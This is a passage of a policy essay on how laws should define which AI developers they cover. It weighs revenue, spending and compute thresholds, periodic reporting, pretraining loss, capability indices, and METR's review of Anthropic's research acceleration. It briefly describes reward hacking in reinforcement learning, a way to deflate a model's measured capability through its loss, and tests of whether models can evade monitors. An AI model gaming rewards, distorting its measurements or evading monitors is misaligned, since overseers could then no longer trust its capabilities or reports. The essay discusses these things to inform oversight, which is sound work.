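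The main argument for covering companies is that danger often comes from what a company does as a whole. Suppose a developer has a very capable autonomous model that has no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Testing each model separately might reveal little to worry about, but someone inside the company could use the two together. Model tests also cannot show that the company guards its research secrets badly or fails to vet new staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

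A company-based law also largely removes the need to define a new model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its assistant in January, connects it to new software in February and sets a hundred copies to work together in March. If the law requires a report on each new model, the developer has to decide three times whether it has made one. It would have to report trivial changes if the definition were broad, and might not have to report the hundred copies if it were narrow.

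Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. Someone still has to judge what is "major", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities will remain hard to measure. But a wrong judgement does less damage, because a developer that mistakenly treated the March change as minor would still have to cover it in the next regular report. Under a release trigger, it might never report the change.

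Covering the company also avoids a problem that grows as AI does more of the research. A developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor with too little compute to trigger the law. A legislator could try to cover every model that descends from a covered one, but would then have to decide how much the model contributed to each discovery. A law that covers the company doesn't require that judgment.

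Legislators could also base the trigger directly on dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would reward developers for not testing for those abilities, since they would then be less likely to find them.

### The case against

Three weeks earlier, a group of experts that Governor Newsom had asked for advice reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for two reasons.

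A test based on the size of a whole business could miss small organisations that build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also small by some ordinary measures, such as number of employees. Such a test would also cover large, established companies in other industries that are only trying AI out.

The second objection applies to revenue and headcount but hardly at all to Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on AI research. The test would not cover a bank with $40 billion in revenue that spends $200 million on AI. Bommasani and colleagues were warning about "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

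The first objection is harder to answer. At the prices and sixfold yearly efficiency gain used earlier, a developer could match a $140 million model for about $23 million after one year and $4 million after two. A test set at $1 billion would still cover the companies with the most advanced models, but it would miss some developers able to match a model that was dangerous two years earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that "we do not have any very good answer" if highly dangerous abilities spread to many developers, although they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

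There is less disagreement about what to examine once a company is covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, including its internal use of AI. Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani are among its many authors, though the paper notes that they need not agree with every claim in it.

### Revenue, research spending and compute spending

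California chose revenue for its heavier tier, although its own experts had warned about customary measures like this one. According to the California State Assembly, a committee added a $100 million revenue test in 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million, among other changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the revenue test and the compute test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the law avoids covering banks and retailers that only experiment with AI.

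The table applies four tests to invented companies whose figures stay the same for three years.

| Company | Revenue above $500 million | SB 53's "large" tier | House bill's "large" tier | $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: $10 million revenue, $3 billion on AI research, a run of 2 × 10^26 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bank: $40 billion revenue, $200 million on AI research, no large run | Yes | No | No | No |
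| Software company: $900 million revenue, $400 million on AI research, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient start-up: $60 million revenue, $150 million on AI research, a run of 3 × 10^25 | No | No | No | No |

The laboratory spends more on AI research than the other three together, yet only the last test covers it. The House bill counts spending, but its $50 million revenue requirement excludes a laboratory that sells almost nothing. None of the tests covers the start-up, the kind of company that worried Bommasani and colleagues.

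Revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, because companies already record it for investors and tax authorities. Research spending is closer to what legislators care about, but it depends on accounting choices. A developer that buys $3 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years records $600 million a year, while a rival that rents the same chips records its whole rental bill. Companies would also have to separate spending on research from spending on serving customers, and they often use the same chips for both.

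A test based only on compute spending is simpler but narrower, because it leaves out salaries and data. A drafter could remove most of the accounting choices by having companies count the chip-hours they use for research and multiply them by a standard price. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations. The rule would then work as a compute threshold for the whole company, and a developer could not avoid it by dividing its research into many smaller runs.

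Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a model threshold, because companies change more slowly than models do. But spending has grown quickly so far. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. A $1 billion test might have missed Anthropic in 2023, and could cover many lesser companies by 2028 if the rest of the industry grows in the same way. Still, covering too many companies as budgets grow is a more tolerable error than missing powerful models as methods improve, which is what a fixed compute threshold does.

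### A laboratory with money but no sales

Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion in January 2027 and in March starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations. It uses the model for its own research, releases a product in mid-2028 and earns $600 million by the end of that year. Under SB 53, it becomes a large developer 22 months after training began, on January 1, 2029.

Until then, the laboratory has only the lighter duties of a smaller developer. Lawfare notes that the duty to publish basic information applies even before a company has revenue. But the laboratory does not have to publish a safety framework, and while it uses its models only internally, it does not have to tell the state about the risks of that use.

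Money from investors is not revenue. Interest on that money might count as revenue, since the statute does not define "gross revenues", but a laboratory earning 4% a year would need more than $12.5 billion in the bank for interest alone to exceed $500 million.

A revenue test therefore has the same weakness as a release trigger. Most developers earn revenue by releasing something, so a company that holds a model back also delays the heavier duties. According to ETO AGORA's copy of the statute, legislators wanted the tier to cover "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $5 billion is well resourced in any ordinary sense, and the tier would cover it if legislators added a spending test as an alternative to the revenue test.

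California's proposed Assure Act would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

### Splitting a company into pieces

A developer that spends $1.8 billion on AI research could split the work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. If a $1 billion threshold applied to each subsidiary separately, neither would reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to four legal methods for dealing with this.

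*Common control* is the most useful for a trigger. The law adds up the figures for all companies that the same person or parent controls, so the two subsidiaries count as one developer spending $1.8 billion. Officials don't have to prove that anyone meant to avoid the law, and the company can work out in advance whether it is covered. Banking regulators use detailed tests of control, which can depend on shareholdings, the power to appoint directors or influence over management.

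Under the *integrated enterprise* test in labour law, courts ask whether nominally separate employers share managers, owners, operations and control over staff. The test could help with two AI companies that have different owners on paper but share a research team.

The other two methods can help creditors, but they usually come too late for a regulator, which needs to know who must report before anything has gone wrong. In *veil piercing*, a court ignores the legal separation between a company and its owners, typically to make the owners pay the company's debts after they have abused that separation. In *substantive consolidation*, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies.

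SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common control but not their compute, counting only what the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and passes it to a sister company, which applies another 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The model's total compute is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. Read literally, however, the law would treat neither company as having used 10^26 operations, and the state might have no frontier developer to hold responsible. A court might reject that reading, but the legislature could settle the question by adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test. The legislature should also specify which company in the group has to file.

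Partnerships are harder to cover. A laboratory and a cloud company might each spend $600 million on a joint research programme without either controlling the other, even if the cloud company owns 20% of the laboratory. The law could count the full joint spending towards each partner that receives the results. This rule would cover some harmless collaborations, so it suits a light reporting duty better than a licensing requirement.

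Ball and Ramakrishnan think bad-faith evasion would be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They are probably right about a developer that suddenly splits in two, but a long-standing partnership that happens to keep both sides below the threshold would look much more innocent.

### What size thresholds have done elsewhere

Companies respond to notches, and some of the clearest evidence comes from France. Many French labour laws apply once a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up worker committees and follow extra steps before collective dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The data contained more than twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50, whereas without the laws the number of firms should fall smoothly as size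 increases.

The three economists estimated what the laws cost from the size of this break and a model of how productive managers come to run larger firms. They found that the laws had the same effect on firms above the threshold as a 2.3% tax on labour. The total loss was 3.4% of GDP with wages as inflexible as they were in France, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The break is plain in the data, but the estimates of loss depend on the model. Some firms may also have under-reported their staff rather than actually stayed small.

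A change to American merger law shows a different response. Companies planning a large enough merger must notify the antitrust authorities in advance, and in 2000 Congress raised the main size threshold to $50 million. Notifications fell by about 70%. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Wollmann found that investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and that mergers between competitors became more common among the exempt deals but not among the larger ones.

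The authorities could still challenge harmful mergers below $50 million, which remained illegal, but rarely heard about them in time. Similarly, a laboratory below California's revenue tier remains liable for harm it causes but doesn't have to send the state the summaries that might reveal a problem early.

### Ten developers are too few for bunching

Bunching just below a threshold, as in France, is good evidence that the threshold affects behaviour. It does not show which firms limited their size because of the threshold, since some firms with 49 employees would have had 49 anyway. It also does not show whether firms really stayed smaller or only adjusted their records. And a lack of bunching does not prove that a rule is harmless. The extra mergers that Wollmann found did not have to cluster at $49 million, because every deal below the new threshold was exempt.

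The method also needs many firms, and frontier AI has about ten. Suppose that each of ten developers has a one-in-ten chance of falling just below a spending threshold for ordinary business reasons. Three or more would do so about 7% of the time by chance, so a careful regulator might wait to see four before suspecting avoidance. If the rule doubled each developer's chance to one in five, the regulator would see four or more only 12% of the time and would otherwise miss the effect.

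In practice the regulator would do worse, because nobody knows that the ordinary chance is one in ten. In France, economists could estimate that chance from thousands of firms of other sizes. With only ten developers, officials would learn more by reading budget papers and asking why any company that planned to spend $1.1 billion spent $990 million.

### One line, several steps or an average

The incentive to stay below a notch depends on how much a developer's costs jump there. Suppose that passing $1 billion in research spending brings duties costing $20 million a year, and that a developer gains 50 cents, after costs, from each extra dollar of research. Cutting $40 million of research would lose it $20 million, the same amount as the duties cost. Any developer planning to spend between $1 billion and $1.04 billion would therefore make more money by cutting back to just below the line.

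If legislators spread the same duties over four steps, at $250 million, $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, each step would add $5 million in costs. No developer would cut its spending by more than $10 million to avoid a step, and a developer that avoided one would still have to meet the requirements of the lower steps. Some duties can also grow continuously, such as an audit that takes one more week for every extra $100 million of spending. But a company either has a licence or does not, so a law that requires licences will always have at least one sharp threshold.

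Averaging a developer's spending over several years makes it harder to avoid a threshold by moving a large purchase from December to January, but it also delays coverage of fast-growing companies. A developer that spends $100 million, $400 million and then $1.6 billion in three successive years averages $700 million a year, so it would fall below a $1 billion threshold in the third year despite spending well over that amount.

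The House bill avoids this problem by using the 36-month total. If this developer spread its spending evenly and met the revenue test, the bill would cover it less than four months into its third year, when its total passed $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's "plans to spend" wording would cover it from the start of that year. A drafter could cover a company as soon as its budget or its last 12 months of spending passes the threshold, and release it only after three years below the threshold, so that a single year of low spending wouldn't end coverage.

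### Spending and revenue on the four tests

A developer controls its research budget as fully as it controls a training run, but it has fewer ways to avoid a spending threshold while getting the same benefit. To stay below the threshold, it has to do less research or have someone else do it. More efficient methods don't help much, because a company that learns to train models cheaply usually has other experiments to pay for. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, but the company's spending would be far above a $1 billion threshold.

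Developers can do without revenue more easily. A laboratory can live on investors' money for years while it uses its models internally, though this delays sales. A company that already has a popular product would give up a great deal of income by doing this, so the revenue test is reliable for established developers but weak for new ones.

The remaining ways to avoid a spending test are to move work to partners and to record research as something else. Both are much easier than stopping the research, so the affiliate and accounting rules matter as much as the dollar threshold.

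Outsiders can see the revenue of listed companies but rarely the AI research budgets of private ones. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may report nothing, as happened under an earlier AI rule in New York. If each company filed a yearly confidential statement of its AI research spending, signed by its financial auditor, officials could check it against the records of chip suppliers and cloud companies.

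### Using both tests

In California and under the House bill, the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a money threshold, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. If exceeding either threshold were enough, a developer would have to stay below both. The spending threshold would cover a rich laboratory with efficient methods, and the compute threshold would cover a small company with one very large model. An efficient start-up could still fall below both, so officials would also need a power, like the European Commission's, to designate a particular model.

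SB 53 also ties many of a covered company's duties to individual models. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can fall outside the framework even when its developer is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid that avoids this gap, in which training one model above the threshold brings all of the company's risky activities under the law.

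Under a federal bill that Anthropic is promoting, outside evaluators would also periodically assess both the laboratory and its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The bill classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". Graduated duties would meet much of that objection. A start-up that exceeded only the compute threshold could be required to file a short notice and incident reports, while a company spending more than $1 billion a year would have to file regular reports and undergo outside assessments.

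## Replacing one-off events with periodic duties

A developer that has to report every quarter gains nothing by holding back a release, because the report is due either way. Mark-to-market taxation works on the same principle. Congress has applied it to a few kinds of assets for more than 40 years but has never extended it to most others, and only some of the reasons for not extending it apply to AI.

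### How mark-to-market removes control over timing

Under mark-to-market, the investor whose $1 million of shares gain 8% in the first year owes $16,000 at the end of that year, whether or not she sells. The law then treats the shares as having cost her $1.08 million, so the next year's tax covers only that year's change in value. If the shares fall, she can claim a loss.

She can still sell whenever she likes, but the date no longer affects her tax. Switching to a better investment adds no tax, so lock-in disappears. Borrowing against the shares doesn't reduce her tax either, since she has already paid tax on the gain. A collar would still limit her future gains and losses, but it would not postpone any tax, and the government would not have to decide how closely it resembled a sale.

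Since 1981, the United States has taxed gains on certain futures contracts every year, even if the trader hasn't sold them. Before then, traders used *straddles*, which are pairs of opposite bets on the same commodity. If silver rose, one bet might gain $1 million while the other lost about as much. The trader closed the losing bet in December to deduct the loss that year, then closed the winning one in January so that the gain was taxed the next year. Congress responded by treating these futures contracts as sold on the last business day of each year. Since 1993, securities dealers have also had to value most of the securities they hold for customers at the year-end market price.

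These were easy cases. Every day, an exchange publishes a price for each futures contract, collects losses, and pays out gains in cash, so the trader has the money for the tax. Dealers already value their holdings daily to run their business.

### Why most assets remain outside

Most assets have no daily price. In *Evaluating Mark-to-Market Taxation of Capital Gains*, Eastman and Qian give a company's intellectual property and reputation as examples of assets that are hard to value every year. They also cite a warning by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that even some convertible securities would cause trouble for taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service, because they trade too rarely to have a clear price. Some proposals exempt assets that nobody trades, but Eastman and Qian expect investors would then move their money into them.

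The second obstacle is a lack of cash. If a family business rose in value from $50 million to $60 million, its owner would owe $2 million in tax at a 20% rate without having received any cash from the gain. She might have to sell part of the business to pay. Governments could instead tax the gain when she sells and add a charge for the delay.

Mark-to-market taxation is also politically difficult because people resent paying tax on money they have not received. Eastman and Qian cite an estimate by Jane Gravelle of the Congressional Research Service that it would raise around $180 billion a year, which suggests that asset owners would resist it strongly. Eastman and Qian also object that a heavier tax on saving would reduce saving and national income. Senate Democrats proposed a yearly tax on billionaires' gains in 2021, but it never reached a vote.

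Finally, nobody knows whether the Constitution allows a general mark-to-market tax. Unless a "direct" tax is on income, Congress must divide it among the states by population, which is close to unworkable. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), a couple who had put about $40,000 into an Indian company challenged a one-time tax of nearly $15,000 on profits the company had kept. The Supreme Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, because the company had realized the income and Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. The majority declined to decide whether Congress can tax a gain that nobody has realized. Four justices wrote or joined opinions saying it cannot.

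### How the obstacles carry over to AI

Periodic duties mostly avoid the constitutional obstacle, because no clause requires a regulator to wait for a release. But in the United States, reporting duties can raise a free speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a California law probably violated the First Amendment in part, by making social media companies report to the state twice a year on how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court treated this as forcing the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A confidential report of test results and security measures is probably much safer than a public report of opinions, so drafters should keep the required contents factual.

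Lack of cash is also less of a problem here than in tax. A developer would have to pay for testing before the model has earned anything, but one that can afford a frontier training run can afford the tests. People who can do the tests well are scarcer than money.

The political objection is weaker for a reporting duty than for a tax, because few companies have to report and the reports cost them little. The objection grows stronger if a bad report can stop a company from using its own model.

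The valuation problem carries over almost completely to AI, where it is harder to solve. A model's danger has no market price, and the developer usually knows far more about the model than the official who has to judge it. The exemption problem also carries over. If a law required reports only on abilities that have an established test, developers could do their riskiest work on abilities that have none.

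### The periodic duties that already exist

| Duty | Interval | Contents | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| EU Code of Practice, model report | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | Updated evaluations and an explanation of why the risk remains acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office |
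| EU Code of Practice, safety framework | At least every 12 months | Review of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it | The AI Office |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Every three to six months, under the version adopted in February 2026 | Risk report on its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards | The public, with redactions |

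California's duty covers models that never leave the company, but it requires developers to summarise "any assessment" without requiring them to carry one out. A large developer must say in its safety framework how it assesses internal risk, yet if it assessed nothing in a given quarter, it could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The legislature could fix this by requiring at least one assessment per reporting period.

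The EU's six-month update applies only to models on the market, so it remains partly a release trigger. The Code also requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. A developer can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, so it can choose a regular schedule but does not have to.

Anthropic's policy covers internal models and sets an interval, but it is voluntary. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and revised it again in July.

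### Pretraining loss as a measure

A periodic report needs something to measure. For tax purposes that is a price, and the nearest thing AI developers have proposed is *pretraining loss*. It measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

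loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss *log-perplexity*.

A threshold based on a model's loss avoids the main weakness of one based on compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to develop it. That prediction fails as methods improve, but an efficient model still has a low loss, however little compute it took.

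On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, measured on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to these figures and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732. At the new pace, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old pace.

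Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that he acknowledged: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any particular danger, it misses progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

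### Same loss, different capability

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures and warned about using them as a limit. His strongest evidence is that models with almost the same loss scored very differently on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
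|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after anyone measures the loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator therefore cannot infer from a higher loss that a model is weak.

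*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would lead companies to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. For example, a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to get a high score in ways its developer did not intend. A rule meant to make AI safer might therefore push developers towards the stage of training they find hardest to control.

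A developer could also manipulate the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could probably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on that text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but a developer could make a subtler change by training its model to treat one token in every thousand as nearly impossible, with a probability of about one in 10^22. Each of those tokens would add about 50 to the total loss, raising the average loss per token by 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.75 and be just as useful for almost everything. To catch this, an auditor would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see what it could really do.

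Even honest figures are hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. He also notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve much of the comparison problem by giving every company the same test data.

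They worry more that a limit would let companies keep discovering better methods without using them. If the limit ended or one company broke it, those unused discoveries could produce a sudden jump, much as an investor can realize a large gain all in one year. They still support Pachocki's proposal because they think the delay would be worthwhile and developers could improve the standard over time.

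Most of these objections apply to a limit on loss and are much weaker against a requirement to report it. Kaplan himself supports sharing the data. If crossing 0.70 has no legal consequence, a developer has little reason to make its model look worse than it is.

### Capability indices

A capability index tests the finished model, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. The Epoch index follows the method of Ho and colleagues. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that they are related roughly like this, where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates models:

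expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The index assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results together. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that this works even when many scores are missing, so a regulator could add a secret test without asking every developer to repeat the old ones.

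The change showed up in the index but not in loss. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

The formula also shows why old benchmarks stop being useful. With *a* set to 1, a model 4 units above a benchmark scores 98.2%, and a model 6 units above it scores 99.8%. The second model is much more capable, but a handful of badly written questions would hide the difference. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting scores on it.

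Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published this update in November 2026. Its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete, and fewer people can provide a comparison as the tasks get longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons were much less certain. If the human times contained a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people, a model's horizon could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a law that attaches duties to a particular horizon,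 but a smaller one for a regulator who wants to know whether progress is speeding up.

METR also tested models on tasks with no automatic answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index built mainly from coding and mathematics would therefore overstate how well a model chooses what research to do.

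Different measures of the same company can also conflict. The loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply in 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's index showed a matching break. In a December 5 note, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer answers. A regulator who received only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion about OpenAI's progress that year.

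Kaplan would replace a single limit with a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, because nobody else can check figures for unreleased models.

### What an outside valuer can see

METR has come closer to doing this job than anyone else. Between mid-August and late October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

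METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's internal index showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution explained about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain.

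An outsider, nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). He points out that OpenAI's scores also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and before AI agents could help much with research. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and might be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR's inside view gives it an advantage on this question, but readers can't see most of what it saw.

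The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on what was missing. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions could not even be described without revealing the information they protected. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so full publication might not have settled the matter. A regulator could ask for the same kind of table in every public version of a periodic report.

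The redactions mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold close to METR's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the July policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Both expected and observed progress count. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

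METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Nothing in this sequence shows bad faith, but when an honest estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9, a company can defend either answer about whether it has passed 2. A drafter should therefore ask for the estimate and its range instead of a yes or no.

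METR's review of the February risk report shows why somebody has to check the evidence behind such reports. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said the report alone did not establish it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. A reader of the published report alone would therefore have had little chance of finding these faults.

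### What banks do at the end of the quarter

A fixed date prevents a company from postponing a report, but it also lets the company plan to look good on that date, as banks have done for decades.

Regulators limit how much a bank can borrow by requiring a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. A bank with $50 billion of capital and $1.25 trillion of assets has a ratio of 4%. If it gets rid of $250 billion of assets for one night, the ratio rises to 5%. Many European banks reported their ratio on the last day of the quarter, whereas American banks had to use averages over the quarter. In a 2015 working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan used confidential daily data on *repos*, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. He found that non-US banks withdrew about $170 billion on average from one large part of the American repo market just before each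 quarter ended, and returned soon afterwards.

Banks do the same with the yearly test that decides how much extra capital the largest banks must hold. In a 2019 working paper for the European Central Bank, Markus Behn and colleagues found that these banks cut back several activities at the end of the year. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose assets were easier to adjust.

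An AI developer could lower some reported figures just as easily. Suppose a company uses 40,000 chips for research run by AI agents, but only 4,000 on the last two days of a 91-day quarter. A report on the last day would show 4,000 chips, while a daily average would show about 39,200. To bring the average down to 20,000, the company would have to use only 4,000 chips for 51 days and give up a good deal of research. After the studies of repo markets, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, required internationally active banks to also disclose figures based on daily averages.

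Averages work badly for short, dangerous events. If a model has administrator access to the company's servers for three days, an official can learn almost nothing about it from the quarterly average. For such risks, the report should give the highest level reached in the period and the date it was reached.

Another remedy is to ask about dates that developers cannot predict. In 1869 Congress stopped requiring national banks to report on known dates and let the Comptroller of the Currency demand their accounts for "any past day". Banks could no longer prepare for the reporting date, because it had already passed when they learned of it. An AI regulator could likewise choose a past date and ask which models were running then, with what access and under what safeguards. The law would have to require developers to keep the logs needed to answer. One random day would catch the three-day event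 only about 3% of the time, and ten random days about 30%, so this method is better at detecting regular practices than rare events.

A developer that evaluates its models at the end of each quarter could, deliberately or by accident, finish a major upgrade on April 1 and use the upgraded model for three months before the next evaluation. A regulator could vary the date, or require an early evaluation whenever a model's score rises by more than a set amount after the last one.

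### Cost and routine

METR's eleven-week visit to Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. At $500,000 a year per specialist, that work would cost roughly $265,000. Quarterly visits would cost a little over $1 million a year, or about 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget. METR studied only one question, though, and a full assessment that also covered security and misuse would cost several times as much.

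Specialists may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Quarterly visits to ten developers would take about 21 person-years of specialist work for that single question, not counting the time of the developers' own staff. Few people can do this work, and the developers want to hire them too. This is a reason to keep most reports short and make long visits only once or twice a year.

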